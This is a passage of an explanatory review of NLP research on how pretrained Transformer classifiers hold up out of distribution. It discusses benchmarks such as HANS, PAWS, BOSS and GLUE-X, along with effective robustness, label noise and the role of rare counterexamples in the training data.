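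The comparison also cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture. The Transformers were a different type of network from the older models, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not train a Transformer from scratch on the labelled data alone. Most of the older models had some pretraining too, because they used word vectors learned from unlabelled text.

### Size, data and possible explanations

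Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and ALBERT, a related model, did not have smaller generalisation gaps. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, could widen the gap. On reading comprehension, DistilBERT lost 10.2 points between CNN and the Daily Mail, compared with 6.6 for BERT Base. RoBERTa generally did better than BERT Large, which the researchers attributed to RoBERTa's larger and more varied pretraining data. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that the data made the difference.

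"Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness" (Hendrycks et al., 2020) offers only tentative explanations for why pretraining might help. The amount of text cannot be the whole reason, because GloVe learned from about 840 billion tokens and BERT from only about 3 billion. The paper suggests that the variety of the text might contribute, as might self-supervised training, which had improved robustness in image classifiers. It rejects the explanation that pretrained models are simply more accurate, because higher in-distribution accuracy does not reliably reduce the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

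They also tested whether sentiment classifiers trained on SST-2 could detect texts unrelated to their task, such as newsgroup posts. Each classifier flagged a text as unrelated when its confidence was low. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unrelated texts, the word-count classifier also wrongly flagged 88% of film reviews, averaged over five sources of unrelated text. BERT Large wrongly flagged 31% and RoBERTa 43%. Flagging texts at random would give 95%, so the pretrained models did much better than the word-count classifier but were far from reliable.

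### How difficult the new domains were

A classifier can keep its accuracy in a new domain because its shortcuts still work there. After training on the telephone conversations in MultiNLI, BERT Base scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as evidence of robustness. However, crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for every genre under the same instructions. Gururangan and colleagues' fastText classifier, which used only the hypotheses, also lost less than 2 points on new MultiNLI genres. BERT's steady accuracy is therefore consistent with understanding the sentences or with relying heavily on the crowdworkers' habits.

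Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that many earlier tests were too easy. To measure how similar two datasets are, they turned each text into a vector with SimCSE, a pretrained network, averaged the vectors in each dataset, and multiplied the cosine of the angle between the two averages by 100. SST and IMDb scored 84.6, among the highest of any pair of sentiment datasets. They then trained T5-large, a pretrained model from 2019 that outputs its answers as text, on Amazon product reviews and tested it on other sources.

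| Test data | Average length in words | Number of labels | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 55 | 3 | 100 | 90.9% |
| IMDb film reviews | 229 | 2 | 36.7 | 92.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 132 | 3 | 49.2 | 89.3% |
| SST film reviews | 19 | 3 | 33.7 | 75.2% |
| SemEval tweets | 20 | 3 | 24.7 | 49.9% |
| DynaSent, sentences chosen or written to be difficult | 14 | 3 | 57.3 | 47.4% |

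Some of these drops are very large, but a change of subject matter explains little of them. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than IMDb is, yet T5-large scored 45 points lower on it. DynaSent and Yelp are the most similar pair in the comparison (89.0), but T5-large scored 47.4% on DynaSent and 89.3% on Yelp. DynaSent differs from the other datasets in how its makers collected it. They selected sentences that were difficult for existing models, then asked people to write new ones that a model would get wrong. Low accuracy on such a dataset shows that the model has weaknesses, but not that it would fail on an ordinary sample of reviews.

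The three difficult datasets also contain much shorter texts. A long review usually expresses the same opinion more than once, so a classifier can miss one phrase and still get the label right. A 14-word sentence contains fewer phrases that indicate the label.

Labels may also mean different things in different datasets. Yuan and colleagues labelled Amazon reviews with one star as negative, those with three as neutral and those with five as positive, and discarded the rest. A three-star review often mixes praise and complaint, while a neutral tweet may simply report a fact. A classifier that has learned the first meaning of "neutral" would mislabel many tweets even if it interpreted their text correctly. IMDb is an easier test because it has no neutral reviews. Differences in labelling cannot fully explain T5-large's score on DynaSent, though. If a test set has equal numbers of each label,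 a classifier that gets every neutral text wrong and everything else right still scores 67%, well above what T5-large scored.

The same problem arises in toxicity detection. T5-large trained on Civil Comments scored 87.2% on new comments from the same source, 85.0% on OLID, a collection of offensive tweets, and 63.8% on Implicit Hate, another collection of tweets. Implicit Hate counts indirect expressions of hatred as toxic, but the people who labelled Civil Comments might not have. Yuan and colleagues' experiments do not separate the effect of a new domain from the effect of a different definition of toxicity.

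Researchers built the BOSS benchmark from experiments with out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. Each of its five tasks has one training dataset and three OOD datasets. The researchers favoured OOD datasets that are unlike the training data and cause a large drop in accuracy. For sentiment, they chose SST, SemEval and DynaSent and left out IMDb and Yelp. This makes sense for a benchmark that should stay difficult as models improve. But results on BOSS can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a classifier typically loses in a new domain, because the researchers selected the datasets partly for the size of the loss.

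### Whether the improvement is more than higher accuracy

A model that is better at a task will usually do better on new data too. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, therefore measured effective robustness. To calculate it, a researcher fits a line β to the ID and OOD accuracies of a set of ordinary models. The effective robustness of a model f is then

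ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

Hendrycks and colleagues did not calculate this, but their film-review results make it possible. Fitting a line to the seven models without a pretrained Transformer, all trained on IMDb, gives

predicted SST-2 accuracy = 75.8 + 0.52 × (IMDb accuracy − 88.2)

RoBERTa's predicted score, given its IMDb accuracy of 94.3%, is 79.0%. It actually scored 91.0%, so its effective robustness is 12.0 points. BERT Base's effective robustness is 9.9 points.

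This estimate depends heavily on the word2vec LSTM. Without it, RoBERTa's effective robustness falls to 7.2 points and BERT Base's to 6.1. The line also fits the seven data points poorly, with IMDb accuracy accounting for only about 6% of the variation in SST-2 accuracy.

Training on SST-2 and testing on IMDb gives a better fit and a smaller advantage:

predicted IMDb accuracy = 78.1 + 0.88 × (SST-2 accuracy − 83.9)

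When trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, RoBERTa is 92.8% accurate, 4.3 points above the predicted 88.5%. BERT Large is only 1.6 points above its prediction. RoBERTa scored 14.7 points higher on IMDb than the average of the older models, and its higher accuracy on SST-2 predicts 10.4 of those points. Higher accuracy in the training domain, an explanation that Hendrycks and colleagues called flawed, therefore accounts for most of RoBERTa's advantage here, but for little of it when the models are trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2.

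Researchers usually fit the line after converting each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 100%. With this conversion, RoBERTa's effective robustness is 9.9 points after training on IMDb and 2.5 after training on SST-2. Both figures are valid only if the line continues beyond the accuracies of the older models, none of which scored above 91.3% on IMDb or 87.5% on SST-2.

Larger comparisons come from question answering, where a model searches a passage for the answer to a question. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) wrote new test questions for models trained on SQuAD, a dataset based on Wikipedia. The models' average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. People's scores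 fell little or not at all, so the new questions were not simply harder.

According to Yuan et al., Miller et al. found in 2021 that the in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy of image classifiers were linearly related. The relation held across architectures, training times and amounts of training data.

Awadalla and colleagues found much the same in question answering. They tested more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, and most of the models trained on all of SQuAD lay near a single line. Architecture, model size and the use of methods that adjust only a small share of the weights made little difference to effective robustness. Two methods designed to improve robustness had no noticeable effect.

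The exceptions were models that had seen few or no training examples from SQuAD. Some answered with no examples, and others used in-context learning, working from a few labelled examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. Both kinds did better on new data than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. For some GPT models, raising the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024 lowered effective robustness.

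Awadalla and colleagues tested only pretrained models, so their study cannot show whether pretraining itself raises effective robustness. It does suggest that fine-tuning can undo some of the benefit of pretraining, because the models that changed least from their pretrained state were the most robust.

### When higher accuracy does not carry over

Yuan and colleagues tested whether OOD accuracy always rises with ID accuracy. They trained versions of T5 and DeBERTa, another pretrained model, varying the model size, training time, number of training examples and number of adjustable weights. They plotted each version's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy.

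For sentiment and most of the toxicity data, OOD accuracy rose roughly linearly with ID accuracy but generally more slowly, so the gap widened as the models improved. In question answering, OOD performance rose slowly at first and then much faster. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models first learned spurious correlations, which helped only on SQuAD, and later learned the task itself.

In NLI, as accuracy on MultiNLI rose, accuracy on ANLI first fell and then recovered. ANLI is a dataset in which people wrote hypotheses to fool a model. According to Yuan and colleagues, classifiers first learn to detect word overlap and similar cues, which are useful on MultiNLI but misleading on ANLI, and more capable classifiers then learn enough about the task to overcome this.

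The explanation is plausible, but the ANLI results are only weak evidence for it. The accuracies in this plot run from about 28% to 38%, and guessing among three labels would give about 33%, so the whole V could consist of classifiers that do slightly worse or slightly better than chance. The researchers also removed outliers by hand before fitting the lines, to make the results clearer. V-shapes did appear on two other NLI datasets, so the pattern is probably not specific to ANLI.

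One toxicity dataset, AdvCivil, reversed the usual relation. Classifiers that did better on Civil Comments did worse on AdvCivil, which adds typos and distracting sentences to comments from the same source. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a growing reliance on spurious correlations that the changes had removed. But a typo can also hide a real insult, which would lower the accuracy even of a classifier that had learned to recognise insults.

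### Robustness methods and large language models on BOSS

Yuan and colleagues also tried five methods meant to make classifiers more robust, and none consistently beat ordinary ERM. The best was FreeLB, which adds small disturbances to the word vectors during training. It improved results on more than half of the datasets, for example raising accuracy from 57.5% to 63.6% on AdvCivil, but it lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 62.2% on Implicit Hate. An ensemble method designed to avoid known biases did much worse, lowering accuracy on MultiNLI from 89.4% to 77.7%.

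Large language models from 2022 and 2023 tended to score lower than fine-tuned classifiers in the classifiers' training domain but higher in new domains. With a few Amazon reviews in its prompt, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 84.6% on Amazon reviews, 6 points below the fine-tuned T5. It outscored T5 by 74.9% to 47.4% on DynaSent and by 68.9% to 49.9% on the SemEval tweets. Ambiguous texts and unpredictable labels therefore cannot explain all of T5's errors on these two datasets.

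The advantage did not extend to every NLI dataset. With MultiNLI examples in its prompt, text-davinci-003 beat T5 on ANLI (50.9% to 36.2%) but did worse than T5 on WANLI (53.3% to 63.3%). Yuan and colleagues also warn that the language models may have seen some of the test data during pretraining, in which case the data would not be out-of-distribution for them and their scores would be too high.

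### Comparing models with people

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the GLUE benchmark with 15 out-of-distribution test sets for eight of its tasks. All 19 pretrained models fine-tuned on the original GLUE data did worse on the new sets. The average score of the best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6. The average for people who saw instructions and a few examples from the original data fell less, from 87.1 to 80.1, although the human scores for three of the tasks were provisional.

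| Task | ELECTRA-large, OOD | People, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 94.7 | 92.4 |
| NLI (trained on MultiNLI) | 76.9 | 84.1 |
| Sentence similarity | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 37.9 | 59.0 |

The grammar task, which uses a correlation score instead of accuracy, accounts for much of the gap between ELECTRA-large and humans. Without it, the model averages 79.9 and humans average 83.2, so the gap shrinks from 5.5 points to 3.3. On sentiment, the model did slightly better than humans.

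Yang and colleagues found a modest benefit from size, which conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' conclusion that larger models have no advantage. In all seven families where they tested more than one size, the largest model lost the smallest share of its original score. RoBERTa Large lost 18.5%, compared with 19.4% for RoBERTa Base. DistilBERT lost 22.8%, slightly more than BERT Base at 21.9%, which agrees with the earlier finding about distillation.

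High accuracy on a new source did not mean that a model relied on the same words as people. Yang and colleagues removed phrases from reviews to see which ones affected the prediction, then compared these with the words that people had marked as reasons for the label. RoBERTa-large averaged 93.1% accuracy on the new sentiment datasets but had the lowest overlap of any model, 11.5 out of 100. ELECTRA-small was less accurate (89.4%) and had the highest overlap, 20.5. Overlap was low for every model, and removing a phrase may have little effect when the rest of the review expresses the same opinion, so the scores do not prove that RoBERTa relied on shortcuts.

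### Wrong labels in the training data

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) raised a different objection in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*: wrong training labels harm pretrained models more than other models. They took ten of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues had used and trained them on SST-2 and IMDb with up to 90% of the labels flipped at random. They measured robustness as the average change in the share of flipped labels divided by the resulting change in accuracy, so a model whose accuracy barely changes scores high.

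| Group of models | Accuracy, no flipped labels | Accuracy, 30% flipped | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs | 86.3% | 82.9% | 245 |
| Word counts and averaged vectors | 82.0% | 75.4% | 136 |
| Pretrained Transformers | 94.3% | 80.4% | 110 |
| ConvNets | 84.3% | 67.8% | 87 |

Mishra and colleagues concluded that pretrained Transformers provide less robust representations when the data is noisy, but their results are less clear. The ConvNets did worse than the Transformers on the same measure, so a lack of pretraining did not protect a model from noise. The accuracies also appear to come from the best model in each group at each noise level, and that model can change. RoBERTa scored 94.3% without noise, while the 80.4% with noise is BERT Base's score.

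The measure also favours models that were never very accurate. In a separate table of each model's maximum validation accuracy, averaged word2vec vectors scored 80.8% with clean labels and 80.5% with 30% flipped. This small drop gave them the highest robustness score. RoBERTa fell further, from 94.9% to 88.7%, but was still 8 points more accurate, so a developer with noisy labels would probably prefer it.

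The experiment provides little evidence about new domains or shortcuts, because the test data came from the same source as the training data and randomly flipping labels does not create a misleading cue. It raises a concern for developers who want a model to learn from a few unusual examples, since a model that does this easily may also learn from mislabelled ones.

### What was still difficult in 2023

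Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, asked which of the usual tests still caused problems for stronger models. They went through 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022 and collected 101 pairs of training and test datasets. They then fine-tuned 19 pretrained models, ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters, three times on each training dataset.

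In 14 of the pairings, at least one model scored over 90% on ID data and lost no more than 3 points on the OOD test. Gupta and colleagues advised researchers to stop using these pairings to study robustness. Models trained on MultiNLI, for example, did well on its other genres and on SNLI, but much worse on DNLI, another NLI dataset. Nearly all the OOD tests for paraphrase detection and for checking claims against evidence remained difficult, and NLI models still failed many challenge sets.

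Models with high accuracy also failed some basic tests. All 19 models scored above 89% at detecting duplicate questions, but one model averaged only 51% on 53 simple tests of skills such as handling negation and synonyms. No model scored above 95% on even half of these tests. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement levelled off, and accuracy on some tests fell by 10 points or more from one size to the next.

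Gupta and colleagues found that adversarial attacks, a common kind of test, had exaggerated the models' weaknesses. In these attacks, a program changes words or letters until the classifier gives a different answer. One program appeared to succeed against GPT-2 XL on 94.9% of MultiNLI examples, but the figure fell to 6% when the researchers counted only changes that kept the correct label and escaped a detector of such attacks. The detector had been trained on the same program's attacks, which made this test unusually favourable to the defence. But for three of the five programs, about 40% of the changes altered the correct label, so many of the supposed errors were not errors. GPT-4 judged whether the correct label had changed, with an estimated error rate of 10% to 20%.

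These results support a narrower claim than the one in the title of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper. Fine-tuned pretrained models keep most of their accuracy when they move between similar sources, such as two collections of film reviews, and are usually more accurate there than older models. On more difficult data they can still lose 40 points of accuracy, and on some tests their advantage is little more than their higher in-distribution accuracy would predict. The percentages come from models released between 2018 and 2023, and Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned no model with more than 13 billion parameters, so new measurements are needed before applying these figures to the much more capable models of 2026.

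## Whether pretrained models need counterexamples in the training data

A pretrained classifier that does well on reviews from a new website may still be relying on shortcuts, because the shortcuts may work there too. Challenge sets such as HANS test for shortcuts more directly, and pretrained models do better on HANS as well. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) argued that this improvement depends on a small number of counterexamples in the training data. The paper claimed that without them, pretrained models do as badly as models trained from scratch.

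### The argument from HANS

Tu and colleagues compared pretrained models with a model that had BERT's architecture but started from random weights and learned only from the labelled data. Hendrycks and colleagues had not made this comparison. Tu and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds. The table gives average accuracies for NLI and for paraphrase detection, where QQP (Quora Question Pairs) is the training dataset and PAWS is the challenge set.

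| Model | MultiNLI (ID) | HANS | QQP (ID) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT architecture from scratch | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT Base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT Large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Their argument about HANS has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretraining raises accuracy on HANS. The model trained from scratch did no better than the 50% available for always answering "entailment", while RoBERTa Large scored 77.1%.
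2. The sentence pairs in HANS are not entirely new to a classifier trained on MultiNLI. The training data contains 727 non-entailments in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, about 0.2% of the total. (McCoy and colleagues counted only 261, perhaps because they matched words differently.)
3. Pretrained models need such examples. Tu and colleagues ranked MultiNLI's non-entailments by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, then deleted increasing numbers from the top of the ranking. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily. With 6.4% of the training data gone, most of the pretrained models were close to 50%, like the model trained from scratch.
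4. The smaller amount of data does not explain the fall. When the researchers deleted the same number of examples at random, accuracy on HANS stayed where it was.
5. Therefore pretraining helps a classifier learn from rare examples that contradict a shortcut, but does not enable it to extrapolate to patterns that are missing from its training data.

### Why the gains on PAWS were small

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests whether a paraphrase detector uses word order. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" contain the same words but have different meanings. The paper reports that QQP has about 1,000 pairs whose two questions contain exactly the same words, and that about 80% of these pairs are paraphrases. A classifier trained on QQP can therefore learn to label two questions as paraphrases whenever they contain the same words.

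To make harder pairs, Zhang and colleagues had a program label each word in a question with its part of speech, or as the name of a person, place or organisation. The program then rearranged words with the same label, using a language model to choose the most natural result. People corrected or rejected bad sentences, and five raters judged whether each remaining pair was a paraphrase. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. They also made a version from Wikipedia sentences, and added more paraphrases to it by translating sentences into German and back.

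The PAWS scores in the table need a different baseline from those on HANS. Only about 31% of the Quora pairs are paraphrases, so a classifier that always answers "paraphrase" would score about 31%, and one that never does would score about 69%, well above all five models. A classifier that answered "paraphrase" for a random three quarters of the pairs would score about 41%, roughly what the model trained from scratch achieved. That model's small lead over BERT Base may therefore mean only that it followed the shortcut less consistently.

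Tu and colleagues gave two reasons why pretraining helped so little. QQP has only 247 counterexamples like those in PAWS, compared with 727 in MultiNLI, and the PAWS sentences are harder, with an average of 20.7 words to 9.2 in HANS and more deeply nested grammar. BERT Base and RoBERTa Base were less accurate on the longer and more complex PAWS pairs. When they fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 examples from HANS or PAWS, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly and only reached about 90% with the full training set.

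Zhang and colleagues' results support the claim that missing examples held BERT back. After they added 11,988 PAWS pairs to QQP, BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, with no loss on QQP. But DIIN, one of the strongest models before BERT, improved almost as much, from 32.8% to 83.8%, and its only pretraining was in its GloVe word vectors. A classifier that represented each question only by its words and two-word sequences barely improved, from 29.0% to 30.0%. With thousands of counterexamples, then, a suitable architecture could learn the distinction without BERT's pretraining, so any special advantage from pretraining would have to appear when counterexamples are scarce.

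### Longer fine-tuning and larger models

Developers commonly fine-tune a model for three or four epochs (passes through the training data). Tu and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 epochs and kept the version with the best in-distribution accuracy. BERT Base then scored 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in McCoy and colleagues' original test. Accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

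The counterexamples took longer to learn. Training loss on non-entailments in which at least 80% of the hypothesis's words came from the premise took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind levelled off around the tenth epoch, compared with around the fifth for overall accuracy. A developer who stops training when in-distribution accuracy stops improving may therefore stop too early.

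Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, argued that larger models and longer training help more than Tu and colleagues had suggested. They tested models after one and six epochs, using only the lexical overlap part of HANS, and reported the median of six runs for each model. They measured reliance on the shortcut as accuracy on entailments minus accuracy on non-entailments.

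| Model | Epochs | MultiNLI (ID) | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 |
| BERT Base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 |
| BERT Large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 |
| BERT Large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa Base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa Base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 |
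| RoBERTa Large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa Large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 7.2 |

The difference between the two accuracies is misleading for BERT Base because it fell by 75 points while their average rose only from about 50% to 53%. The model no longer answered "entailment" for almost every example, but it still could not tell which hypotheses followed from their premises. RoBERTa Base learned to make this distinction, and its average rose from about 55% to 87%.

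Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Tu and colleagues averaged over all three parts of HANS, and lexical overlap was the easiest part for the models whose results they broke down by category. They reported gains of 5 to 10 points on HANS from larger models and more pretraining data, and described only the gains on PAWS as marginal. Bandel and colleagues also found PAWS difficult. After six epochs, their best model, ELECTRA Large, still mistook 58% of the non-paraphrases for paraphrases.

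Bandel and colleagues attributed the advantage of larger models to pretraining. They ranked 3,000 unseen sentences by the probability several language models assigned them, then compared how well large and small versions of BERT and RoBERTa predicted the words. The large versions' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 4% to 8% lower on probable sentences and 15% to 33% lower on improbable ones. This fits the idea that larger models handle unusual text better, but the comparison didn't test whether they learn better from unusual labelled examples.

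### Training on several datasets at once

For shortcuts with very few counterexamples, Tu and colleagues proposed multi-task learning, in which a model trains on several datasets together. The datasets share the pretrained network, but each has its own final layer. They added SNLI, QQP and PAWS when MultiNLI was the main dataset, and MultiNLI, SNLI and HANS when it was QQP.

| Model and challenge set | Main dataset only | Multi-task learning |
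|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, HANS | 62.5% | 68.2% |
| RoBERTa Base, HANS | 74.1% | 72.8% |
| BERT Base, PAWS (Quora) | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| RoBERTa Base, PAWS (Quora) | 42.6% | 51.7% |
| BERT Base, PAWS (Wikipedia) | 46.9% | 52.0% |
| RoBERTa Base, PAWS (Wikipedia) | 49.6% | 57.7% |

Accuracy on the main dataset changed by at most one point. Multi-task learning did not help RoBERTa on HANS, possibly because RoBERTa already learned well from MultiNLI's own counterexamples. The gains on PAWS were large, but even 51.7% is well below what a model would score by never answering "paraphrase".

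The extra datasets might have helped only because they contained counterexamples themselves. To test this, Tu and colleagues deleted the 727 counterexamples from MultiNLI, an extra dataset in this experiment. BERT's accuracy on the Quora version of PAWS fell from 45.9% to 44.3%, close to the 45.0% after a random deletion of the same size. Deleting 228 counterexamples from QQP instead reduced accuracy to 38.2%, only about 2 points above BERT's score without multi-task learning, whereas deleting 228 random QQP examples reduced it only to 44.3%. Most of the benefit therefore depended on fewer than one in a thousand of QQP's 364,000 training examples. This is stronger evidence than the HANS deletion that a few counterexamples matter, because the researchers removed little else.

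*Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023) used image and text datasets to test a form of multitask learning in which the extra task is to continue pretraining on the main task's own texts or images. It compared this with Just Train Twice, a method that retrains a model with extra weight on the examples it first got wrong. Where the data had few or no group labels, multitask learning often had higher worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice. A version with added regularisation, which restricts what the model can learn, did so consistently.

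### What the deletion experiment establishes

Deleting counterexamples also makes the shortcut more reliable. In the invented film reviews, the director's name agrees with 95% of the labels, so a classifier that identifies opinions with 97% accuracy follows the opinion when the two conflict. After the 50 counterexamples are deleted, the name agrees with every remaining label, and following it is the most accurate strategy on this data unless the classifier can identify every opinion correctly. The random deletions don't control for this, because they leave the name's reliability at about 95%.

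The sharp drop in accuracy on HANS therefore shows that pretrained models follow a cue with almost no exceptions in the training labels, but not that they are unable to extrapolate. A fairer test of extrapolation would also remove the high-overlap entailments from the training data, so that the labels would no longer favour either answer for high-overlap pairs.

Counterexamples may help for either of two reasons. They may teach a model which constructions make the shortcut fail, as Tu and colleagues believe, or they may only make the shortcut less reliable, so that what the model learned in pretraining can outweigh it. If the first explanation is right, accuracy should improve mainly on the kinds of sentence that the counterexamples illustrate.

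The results for the three parts of HANS are mixed on this point. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples are for lexical overlap, and the rest are for subsequences and constituents. Multi-task learning raised BERT's accuracy by 13.7 points on lexical overlap, 2.8 on constituents and 0.4 on subsequences, as the first explanation predicts. But RoBERTa Base, without multi-task learning, beat BERT Base by 12.7 points on lexical overlap, 10.9 on constituents and 11.2 on subsequences, so more pretraining helped about as much where counterexamples were scarce. Tu and colleagues say that RoBERTa's larger pretraining data helped mainly on lexical overlap, but the differences between these gains are too small to support this.

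Another complication is that deleting 6.4% of MultiNLI's training data removed about 25,000 examples, roughly 35 times the 727 counterexamples with complete overlap. Most of the deleted hypotheses therefore contained at least one word that was not in the premise. Since accuracy fell gradually, the models had probably learned something from these partial counterexamples that also applied to complete overlap, which would be a modest kind of extrapolation.

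HANS sentences also come from a small number of templates, which models learn very easily. A few hundred counterexamples may be enough for HANS but not for more varied text, as the results on PAWS suggest. *Fighting Bias with Bias* (2023) describes a similar experiment without templates. A program splits an existing dataset so that models train on examples that fit its biases and are tested on examples that go against them. The resulting tests were about as difficult as HANS and covered more kinds of bias. Models therefore also rely on shortcuts in text that isn't written from templates, although this method makes the shortcuts more reliable in the training data.

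RoBERTa Large held up slightly better than the other models as Tu and colleagues deleted more examples, which suggests that pretraining may sometimes make up for missing counterexamples. But it still lost much of its accuracy on HANS, despite being pretrained on ten times as much text as BERT.

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned a much larger model on MultiNLI: Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. They then trained it further on up to 73,080 examples written by another copy of the model. When every entailment in this extra data had complete word overlap and no other example did, accuracy on HANS non-entailments with lexical overlap fell towards zero.

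This extends Tu and colleagues' finding to a model about 20 times the size of BERT Large, but it has the same limitation. In the extra data, overlap predicted the label perfectly, so the classifier could fit those examples using overlap alone. Even classifiers already trained on MultiNLI's counterexamples came to rely on overlap. Llama-2 is also much less capable than the language models of 2026, and neither experiment shows how those models would respond to the same training.

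Zhang and Pavlick expected ordinary machine-written data to strengthen the shortcut as well, but it did not do so consistently. The generated data still contained counterexamples, though they were slightly rarer than in MultiNLI. Overlap pairs labelled "entailment" outnumbered other overlap pairs by about 11 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 in MultiNLI by the same count.

### Separating biased data from unfamiliar inputs

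In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue that pretraining helps classifiers extrapolate but does not correct for biases in the training data. This appears to contradict Tu and colleagues, but the disagreement is partly about the meaning of "extrapolation". Cohen-Wang and colleagues mean handling inputs unlike any in the training data, such as photographs taken at night when all the training photographs were taken by day. Tu and colleagues mean handling examples that contradict a shortcut when the training data contains no such examples.

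Cohen-Wang and colleagues begin with logistic regression. Suppose that the training inputs vary only in some directions, which together form the subspace W, and that the loss has a minimum. If gradient descent starts from weights w_init, it ends at

ŵ = w* + P⊥ w_init

Here w* depends only on the training data, and P⊥ keeps the part of the starting weights that lies outside W. Suppose a film review is represented by the director's name, the opinion and the number of emojis, and no training review contains an emoji. Each update changes a weight in proportion to its input, which is always zero for emojis, so the emoji weight keeps its pretrained value. The weights on the name and the opinion end up the same wherever they started. Pretraining can therefore affect how this classifier treats emojis, but not how much it relies on the name.

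The theorem is correct, but it treats pretraining only as a choice of starting weights for fixed inputs. BERT's pretraining also changes how the network represents a sentence, which can make the core feature easier to detect and so reduce the need for a shortcut. The theorem also assumes that the loss has a minimum, which excludes data that a linear classifier can fit perfectly, where the weights keep growing.

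Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared an image classifier trained from scratch with two pretrained ones and created four differences between training and test data:

- Half of the training images had a colour tint specific to their label, while the test images had random tints.
- Some labels were rare in training and common in the test.
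- The test images had tints, but the training images did not.
- The test images were upside down.

Pretraining gave almost no effective robustness in the first two cases, where everything in the test could have appeared in training. It gave a substantial amount in the last two, where the test images were unfamiliar.

The researchers then used a classifier to split existing test sets into images that resembled ImageNet and images that did not. On sketches and artistic renditions, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the unfamiliar images. However, the familiar groups contained only 162 sketches and 588 renditions. On a third test set, made to resemble ImageNet closely, none of 55 pretrained models had an effective robustness above 1.8 points. The largest of these models had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images.

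All of these experiments used images, but one exception to the main result is relevant to text. The pretrained models did show some effective robustness when 90% of the training images, instead of half, had the tint of their label. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that images with other tints were then so rare that they were almost unfamiliar, and that pretraining helped the models learn from the few available. They explain Tu and colleagues' results the same way. McCoy and colleagues counted about 11% of the complete-overlap pairs in MultiNLI as counterexamples, so the overlap shortcut is closer to the 90% experiment than to the main one.

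This explanation makes the two papers compatible, but it also makes the rule harder to test. If pretraining helps with a biased dataset, one can always say that the counterexamples were rare enough to count as unfamiliar. To predict whether pretraining will help with a new text dataset, one would have to decide beforehand how rare they must be. Results on HANS are especially hard to interpret because its sentences contradict the overlap shortcut and also have an unusual style. Pretraining might improve accuracy by helping with either problem.

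Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that pretraining can greatly reduce the number of counterexamples a developer needs. In the photographs of celebrities, 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond. When the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the full dataset, it gained little effective robustness. They also fine-tuned the same pretrained model on just 64 images, half of them photographs of women and half copies with the hair colour changed. This model had high average accuracy and was more robust than the one fine-tuned on the full dataset, even though the 64 images included no men. Models trained from scratch needed many more edited pairs to reach a similar accuracy.

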